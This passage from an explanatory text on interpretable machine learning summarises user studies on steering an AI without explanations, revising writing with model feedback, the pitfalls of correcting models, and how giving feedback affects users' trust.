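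### Steering an agent without an explanation

In *Actionable AI*, Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) gave people controls for an AI without telling them what the controls did or how the AI worked. In their game, the AI moved a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Twenty-two pairs of players had half an hour to guide the cart past a series of gates. One player had the controls, two circles on the screen that could be moved and resized, while the other could see the gates and give directions.

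Fourteen teams averaged more than one gate in a row before the pole fell or the cart left the screen, which the researchers count as a good performance. Seven teams did worse, and the researchers lost the game data for one. The best team averaged 11 gates in a row.

The experiment had no group that left the circles alone throughout, so it cannot show how many gates the cart would have passed without the players' help. Some teams might have passed more gates if they had left the circles alone. All seven weaker teams did best on their first attempt, when they benefited from the circles' original settings. One of them passed 12 gates in a row without changing anything, then never passed more than one in a row until its last attempt. The best team interfered little, and its circles overrode the AI in only about 5% of the cart's moves.

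Many players misunderstood their controls. The circles attract the cart, but when the cart moves towards a large circle, the pole tips the other way. The AI then moves the cart back under the pole, away from the circle. These players saw the cart move away and wrongly concluded that the circles repelled it. They could still use the circles to steer because they correctly predicted what the cart would do.

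### Revising a message instead of a model

Wang, Venkatesh and Lim (2022), in *Interpretable Directed Diversity*, left the model alone and had people revise their own writing. Seventy writers recruited online wrote short messages encouraging people to exercise, and revised each one twice. Some got no feedback. Others saw two scores, one for how motivating the message was and one for how much it differed from earlier messages. Some of them also saw up to three kinds of explanation:

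- attributions, which highlighted the words that most lowered a score
- comparisons, which showed which edits had raised or lowered the score
- counterfactual suggestions, which offered replacement words and predicted their effect.

Attributions and comparisons together made the messages more varied. In a separate test, 125 people judged pairs of these messages to be more different from each other than pairs written without feedback. Adding counterfactual suggestions brought no further benefit.

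Scores for motivation also rose as writers revised their messages. But 60 other people who rated the final versions found no significant difference in quality between messages written with and without feedback. The writers may have learned to write what the model scores highly, like loan applicants who set up a direct debit because it raises their score with the lender's model. Wang and colleagues suggest another reason, that writers were also trying to be original, and scores for originality and motivation tended to move in opposite directions.

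Some suggestions were bad. In an earlier trial with 15 students, the software suggested that one student replace "organic" with "arsenic trichloride", a highly toxic compound, and predicted that both scores would rise. The student's next draft recommended "arsenic trichloride vitamins".

### How corrections can do harm

Users can be wrong, and a correction may do harm that nobody notices, in which case an undo button like EluciDebug's doesn't help. The diabetes system let users exclude patients over 80 from the training data. If few of the test patients are that old, the model's measured accuracy will barely change, even if its predictions for people over 80 become much worse.

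A correction can also remove a reason from the explanation without changing how the model behaves. Suppose a lender deletes age from its data, but its model can still use the length of each applicant's credit history. Older people tend to have longer histories, so the model may keep refusing them even though age no longer appears in its explanations.

Teso and Kersting used images that two different rules classified equally well, then corrected the models' explanations to favour one rule. A model designed to rely on few features moved towards that rule, but one that spread its weight over many features barely changed. Both rules gave the right answers, so checking the second model's answers would not have shown that the correction had failed.

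People can correct a chatbot by typing. Suppose it tells someone that two medicines are safe together because the dose of one is only 4 milligrams, and they reply that the dose is 40. The model can use this in its next answer because the reply is now part of the text it works from. But its weights stay the same, so it may make the same mistake with the next person. The dose may also have had nothing to do with the first answer, since a model's stated reasons can differ from its real ones. In that case, the correction may change the explanation but not the advice. Correcting a patient's concepts in a concept bottleneck model changes that patient's result, but it also leaves the model itself unchanged.

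In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), participants corrected a simulated system that located objects in photos. Giving feedback made them trust the system less and think it less accurate, whether or not it had improved.

The researchers extended this work in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). People who adjusted the boxes around objects thought the system was less accurate than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Believing that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference. But when people adjusted the list of words that best identified a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion, their trust did not fall, and they thought the system was becoming more accurate although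 its accuracy never changed. People's impressions while correcting a system are a poor guide to its quality, so designers should also show them its measured accuracy.

### Whether control without understanding is actionable

The players in the pole-balancing game had controls but no explanation, and control alone does not meet the definition of an actionable explanation. By experimenting, many of them worked out their own explanation, such as "a bigger circle pushes the cart away". It described the circles wrongly but correctly predicted the effect of the players' actions, so it was actionable for the players whose steering it helped.

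Such an explanation may stop working when the model changes. If someone switched off the AI that balanced the pole, a bigger circle would pull the cart towards it, and the players would steer the wrong way. A player who understood why the cart moved away could predict this.

Kulesza and colleagues offer some evidence that understanding improves control. Participants who understood EluciDebug better tended to produce better sorters, but the correlation was only 0.28. The correlation also combined both groups, so it may just reflect one group having better tools and scoring higher on the test of understanding.

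The game was well suited to learning by trial and error, because players saw the effect of each change immediately and lost only a few seconds when they failed. One of the weaker teams missed 39 gates. A doctor cannot learn how a risk model behaves by making that many mistakes with patients, and a loan applicant may have to wait months to try again. They need an explanation that shows them what to expect before they act.

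A refused applicant is also unlikely to get this kind of control, because a lender has little reason to let applicants change the model that decides who gets a loan. Correcting a model is more realistic for people who want the same thing from it as its owner does, such as a hospital's staff or someone sorting their own email.
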